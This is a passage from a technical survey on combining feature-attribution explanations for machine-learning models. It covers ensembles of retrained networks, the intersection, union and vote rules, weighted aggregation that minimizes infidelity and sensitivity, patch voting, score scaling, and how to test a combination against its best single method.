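In simulations with boosted trees, averaging 25 models lowered the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. The hardest pair in the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, improved more slowly. Its flip rate was 45 percent for single models, 30 percent for ensembles of 25 and zero for ensembles of 50. The zero is probably an artifact, because only 50 models were available and every ensemble of 50 would contain the same ones. The gap was only about 0.15σ, so by the formula,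 this pair needs about 120 models and would have a flip rate of about 14 percent with 50.

To save computing time, Caraker and colleagues propose starting with five models and adding more, up to 25, only if some pairs remain unclear. They estimate that this takes about 12 models per dataset on average. Testing repeatedly raises the risk of declaring a false difference, and they present the procedure as a practical heuristic. Most of their evidence for DASH comes from boosted trees. Neural networks may need larger ensembles, since they had far more unstable pairs on the breast cancer data.

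### A discovery tool or an explanation of one network?

Averaging attributions over several networks shows which features networks trained in a certain way tend to use, so it suits scientific discovery. But averaging only removes differences between the networks. If they all rely on the same shortcut, such as the message headers in Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier, the average will consistently give that shortcut a high score.

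An averaged explanation can be wrong about the network that is deployed. Xiang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on 50 bootstrap samples of CIFAR-10 and explained its classification of a ship. The highest score was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. The combined map highlights mainly the ship. If the deployed network were the one that relied on the water, the combined map would hide a fault that the network's own map could have revealed.

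One solution is to show the deployed network's own scores next to the averaged ones, as Caraker and colleagues recommend. Another is to deploy the whole ensemble. If decisions come from the average prediction of ten networks, their averaged Integrated Gradients scores are faithful to the deployed system and more stable than those of a single network. Each prediction and explanation then takes ten times as much computing.

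Training usually takes most of the computing time. DASH with 68 models requires 68 training runs. LOCO multiplies the number of networks by the number of features plus one, so ten networks and 20 features require 210 runs, whether one combines the networks or their explanations. This is practical for a laboratory with a small table of measurements, but if a network takes a week to train, 68 runs would occupy the same hardware for more than a year.

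## Does combining different attribution families help?

A developer who can't do 68 training runs can still combine the results of several attribution methods on her one network in a family ensemble. The methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

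Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on tables, news texts and photographs. On COMPAS, a table with seven features about criminal defendants, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. But plain gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed with the two methods that multiply by the input. In news texts, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, with image regions as features, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, with pixels as features.

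Some measures hide disagreement. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists share 71 percent of their features on average, so high overlap there is weak evidence of agreement.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit-risk model but ordered them differently. About 71 percent of feature pairs were in the same order (Kendall's rank correlation was 0.43, which was not statistically significant). The paper therefore describes combining the sets of top features as more defensible than averaging the scores. But intersecting the two top-ten lists would leave out LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, because it ranked eleventh under SHAP.

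When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements between attribution methods, 86 percent of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favorite method, or "I don't know." Networks can also be trained so that the methods agree more, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did, but combining the methods doesn't require changing the network.

### Intersection, union and majority vote

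Suppose that features 1 to 4 matter, and that three methods select {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,3,5} and {1,2,4,6}. Three simple rules give different lists:

| Rule | Combined list | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection (selected by all three) | {1,2} | 0.5 | 1 |
| Union (selected by at least one) | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | 1 | 0.67 |
| Majority vote (selected by at least two) | {1,2,3,4} | 1 | 1 |

The vote succeeds only because no two methods make the same mistake. One method misses feature 4 and another misses feature 3, so both features still get two votes, while the irrelevant features 5 and 6 get one vote each. If the third method also selected {1,2,3,5}, the vote would return that list, with recall and precision of 0.75, although the first method alone is perfect.

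Related methods can make the same mistakes. On the saturated function from the first section, plain gradients and gradient times input both miss the only feature, while Integrated Gradients finds it. A majority vote among these three methods drops the feature, but the union of their selected features keeps it.

The rules also differ in stability. Suppose each method selects a relevant feature in 75 percent of runs, independently of the other methods. Two runs of a single method then differ on that feature 38 percent of the time. When three methods are combined, two runs differ 49 percent of the time under the intersection, 26 percent under the vote and 3 percent under the union. But the union also includes more irrelevant features. An irrelevant feature that each method selects 10 percent of the time enters the union 27 percent of the time and passes the vote only 3 percent of the time.

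### What averaging can remove

Averaging the scores has the same limit as voting. Suppose that m methods estimate the same quantity, that each has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average then contains the same factor as Paillard and colleagues' formula for combined networks:

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)$$

Averaging three methods leaves 33 percent of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, 53 percent if the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3, and 93 percent if ρ is 0.9. As more methods are added, the remaining fraction approaches ρ. Averaging doesn't reduce a systematic error that all the methods share.

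Combining attribution methods may add little when they already give similar results. In *MAC-Net*, Rahman, Orka and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the cognitive test scores of 6,500 adolescents from brain activity during tasks. They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, and averaged the three results into a consensus score. The rank correlation between any two methods was above 0.996.

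The methods' errors may have a much lower correlation than 0.996. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 100 across features, and each method adds an unrelated error with a variance of 0.2. Two methods would then have a correlation of 100/100.2, or 0.998, even though their errors are uncorrelated. Rankings can also agree because the methods share a large error. In both cases, the consensus ranking is nearly the same as each method's own, so averaging adds almost nothing.

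Rahman and colleagues point out that all three methods use gradients and share a network and a baseline, so their agreement doesn't establish that the highlighted brain regions matter biologically. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, likewise treats disagreement as a warning sign but notes that agreeing methods can all be wrong. In the brain study, the exact ranking also changed between networks trained on different parts of the data. Averaging across methods can't remove that variation, though averaging across retrained networks may.

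If some methods are much noisier than others, a plain average can be worse than the best method alone. If three methods have unrelated errors with variances of 1, 9 and 9, their plain average has an error variance of 2.1. Giving the best method a weight of 9/11 and the others 1/11 each would reduce the variance to 0.82. Nobody knows these variances for a real network, so the weights have to be based on something measurable.

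### Learning the weights

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, introduced a procedure for learning a combination that is less complex than its members. They also derived a combined Shapley explanation that minimizes sensitivity to changes in the input. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, extended the idea to faithfulness. For each prediction, they look for the weights that solve

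$$\min_{\omega}\; Q\Big(\sum_i \omega_i \phi^i\Big), \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

Here φⁱ is the attribution from method i, and Q is a score for which lower is better. Q can be the average squared change in the attribution when one adds noise to the input, infidelity (the measure of faithfulness from the section on measurement), or the sum of the two. Each choice makes Q a convex quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver finds the best weights.

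For infidelity, Decker and colleagues prove that the combination's score equals the weighted average of its members' scores minus a term that measures how much their predictions differ:

$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i Q(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}_I \sum_i \omega_i \big(I^{\top}(\phi^i - \phi^\omega)\big)^2$$

Suppose a change I lowers the output by 5, and two methods predict drops of 3 and 7. Each has a squared error of 4, but their average predicts 5 and has no error. If they predict 6 and 8 instead, their average predicts 7 and has a squared error of 4. This is better than the methods' mean error of 5 but worse than the first method's error of 1. Optimized weights avoid this loss by giving the first method all the weight, so they can never do worse than the best single method on the samples used to fit them.

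The published version of the formula, which covers more measures than infidelity, fails for robustness. If two methods give different but constant attributions, their combination is also constant and has zero sensitivity, but the formula gives it a negative sensitivity. Replacing each attribution with its change under noise corrects the formula. Under the corrected formula, averaging helps when the methods' attributions change in different directions.

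A second theorem limits how much worse the weights can perform on new samples. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m fitting samples. But with seven methods, 50 fitting samples (the number used in the experiments) and 90 percent confidence, the limit is more than three times the worst possible score, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence that 50 samples are enough comes from the experiments, which scored the combinations on 200 new samples per image.

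The table shows results for a ResNet18 network on 500 ImageNet images. Each column uses a different set of seven methods, and lower values are better in both.

| Attribution | Average sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.483 | 2.916 |
| Plain average | 0.529 | 2.928 |
| Weights for robustness | 0.410 | 2.956 |
| Weights for faithfulness | 0.471 | 2.595 |
| Weights for both | 0.427 | 2.729 |

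Decker and colleagues compared combined attributions with the best single method on five networks, measuring robustness and faithfulness. The plain average did worse than the best single method in nine of the ten comparisons, while weights optimized for both qualities did better in all ten. Optimizing for only one quality could make the other worse. On ResNet18, weights optimized for robustness gave a less faithful explanation than the best single method.

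The robustness results may be too favorable. The objective keeps the weights fixed when the input changes, but in practice a slightly altered image would get its own weights. Since the weights varied greatly from image to image, they might also differ between similar images, making the combined attribution less robust than measured. Optimizing for robustness alone would also give all the weight to a constant attribution if one were included.

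Combining more methods improved sensitivity, which fell from 0.52 with two methods to 0.43 with three and 0.41 with five, but adding more after that made no difference. In another test, on 100 images, sensitivity was 0.65 for three gradient-based methods, 0.49 for three perturbation methods, and 0.46 for all six together. Infidelity was also lowest for all six. Decker and colleagues take this as support for mixing families, but the mixture also had twice as many methods. In the first test, going from three methods to six lowered sensitivity by a similar amount without adding another family.

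Finding the weights for both qualities took about 8 seconds per image on ResNet18 and 39 seconds on the larger DenseNet121. That is fast enough for explaining a disputed medical scan but too slow for explaining every image in a large collection.

### Voting on image patches and table columns

*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, April 2026) reports when voting among attribution methods finds the most influential parts of an image. The researchers used ten methods to rank patches of 14 × 14 pixels, then combined the rankings with four voting rules. One rule, the Borda count, gives each patch points based on its position in each ranking.

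In the theory behind the rules, each ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and larger errors are exponentially less likely. Because the true ranking is unknown, Xu and colleagues used the combined ranking in its place and kept only as many methods as they needed to fit this noise model. The table shows how a ResNet-18 performed after they masked the top 20 patches. Lower values are better because masking influential patches should hurt performance.

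| Ranking | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: unchanged predictions | Skin images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Voting, all methods | 0.35–0.39 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Voting, filtered methods | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.48–0.49 |

Voting with all ten methods was worse than the best single method on ImageNet. With filtering, all four voting rules beat the best single method on accuracy, but that method still changed more of the network's predictions.

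The improvement may come from leaving out the worst methods rather than from the noise model. The filter keeps the "top-n" explanations, and Xu and colleagues don't specify how they order them. If the order reflects quality, this selection alone could explain the gain. One could test this by combining two equally good sets of methods, one that fits the noise model and one that doesn't, and comparing the results.

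Xu and colleagues also trained networks on separate parts of the data to make their explanations more independent, but found no meaningful difference in ensemble quality. This is consistent with the variance formula, because the experiment made the networks more independent without making the attribution methods less similar.

In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) combined DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation on eight tabular datasets. Their rule averages the feature ranks, lowers the rank of features with small scores, and penalizes features whose scores differ in sign between methods. They designed the rule to prevent scores of opposite sign from canceling out. For example, if three methods give a feature scores of v, v and −2v, the plain average is zero, even though all three scores mark the feature as relevant.

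An explanation counted as robust if it had a high rank correlation with the explanations of similar cases, and if the same was true in its neighborhood. The plain average gave more of these robust explanations on four of the eight datasets, the new rule gave more on three, and neither gave any on the eighth. On white wine data, 56.5 percent of explanations were robust under the plain average and 7.5 percent under the new rule. On ocean data, the figures were 53.5 and 79.1 percent. The comparison is rough because the new rule ignores signs in its final ranking and the plain average doesn't.

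A combination can be more robust than its most robust member, since the optimized weights of Decker and colleagues gave lower sensitivity than any member. Vascotto and colleagues state that this can't happen, and in their example on the Adult income data, the combinations fell between their members in robustness. The three methods in the tabular study are closely related, so their errors may be too similar for averaging to help much.

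### Scores with different meanings

Almost all the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. Researchers therefore rescale the scores before averaging, but the result can depend on how they do it. In the investment example from the first section, the gradient gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.05 and 10, while their contributions to the final sum are 1,050 and 500. Averaging the two attributions can put either investment first:

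| Scaling before averaging | x₁ | x₂ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 525.5 | 255 | x₁ first |
| Divide by the sum of absolute scores | 0.39 | 0.61 | x₂ first |
| Divide by the largest score | 0.55 | 0.74 | x₂ first |
| Stretch to the range from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

All of these scalings except "None" are in use. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of whether explanations are fair to different groups, divides by the sum of absolute scores. Decker and colleagues take absolute values and divide by the largest, and Rahman and colleagues stretch absolute scores to the range from 0 to 1. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which combines explanations of different kinds of model, scales each attribution to length 1, which would also put x₂ first. Taking absolute values hides which features count against a prediction, so a rejected loan applicant couldn't tell which features had hurt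 her application.

This example supports a more basic objection that an average of methods answering different questions answers none of them. An investor can use the gradient to decide where to put her next dollar and the contributions to see where her money came from, but she can't use a score of 0.39 for either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

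Even a simple model can have several correct explanations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient sets. One classifier in the section on guarantees has two such sets, {1} and {2,3}. With all three features present, its Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Averaging them with a list that marks only feature 1 gives about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. These averages are no longer Shapley values, and they don't show that features 2 and 3 together are sufficient without feature 1.

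The objection doesn't apply when all the methods estimate the same quantity. Estimates of Shapley values that use the same background data differ only by error, which averaging can reduce. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and how they assign credit for interactions, and looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree, so that the choice between those methods matters less there.

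A combination can also have a clear meaning of its own. If the weights minimize infidelity, the combined scores predict how much the output falls when parts of the input are altered, and they do so better than any other weighted average of the members. This holds regardless of what the members' scores originally meant, but only for the kind of alteration used to fit the weights. A union is a list of candidates that at least one method found, which is useful to a biologist who can test them and discard the false alarms. An auditor usually learns more from seeing the attributions separately, because a large gradient next to a small contribution is itself informative.

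### Testing a combination against its best member

The theorem by Decker and colleagues shows that beating the average of the members is easy. A useful combination has to beat the best single method, and a fair test takes four steps:

1. Decide what the explanation should tell the user, and choose several measures that fit this purpose.
2. Use one set of inputs to fit the weights, set any filters and pick the best single method.
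3. Compare the combination with that method on new inputs, using lists of the same length and similar computing time.
4. Repeat the comparison with slightly changed inputs and with retrained networks.

Equal length matters because the union in the earlier example selects six features, and a single method allowed to select six might also have found all four relevant ones. Equal computing time matters because a method that averages noisy copies could use the extra time to average more copies.

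Several measures are necessary because measures of the same quality often disagree. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues evaluated 17 methods with 20 measures. In their image tests, measures of faithfulness agreed on a method's rank significantly better than chance in only 44 percent of cases, and measures of robustness did so in 40 percent. An advantage on one measure may therefore not hold on another. The order of the chest X-ray networks likewise depended on the measure as well as the attribution method.

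The experiments on family ensembles described here measured stability, faithfulness or both, but none measured recall on features known to be relevant. Reynolds and Pan's planted genetic variants would allow such a test. One could combine the rankings from plain gradients and smoothed Integrated Gradients, cut the combined ranking to the same 5,530 places, and check whether it contains more than the 244 planted variants that the better method found alone.
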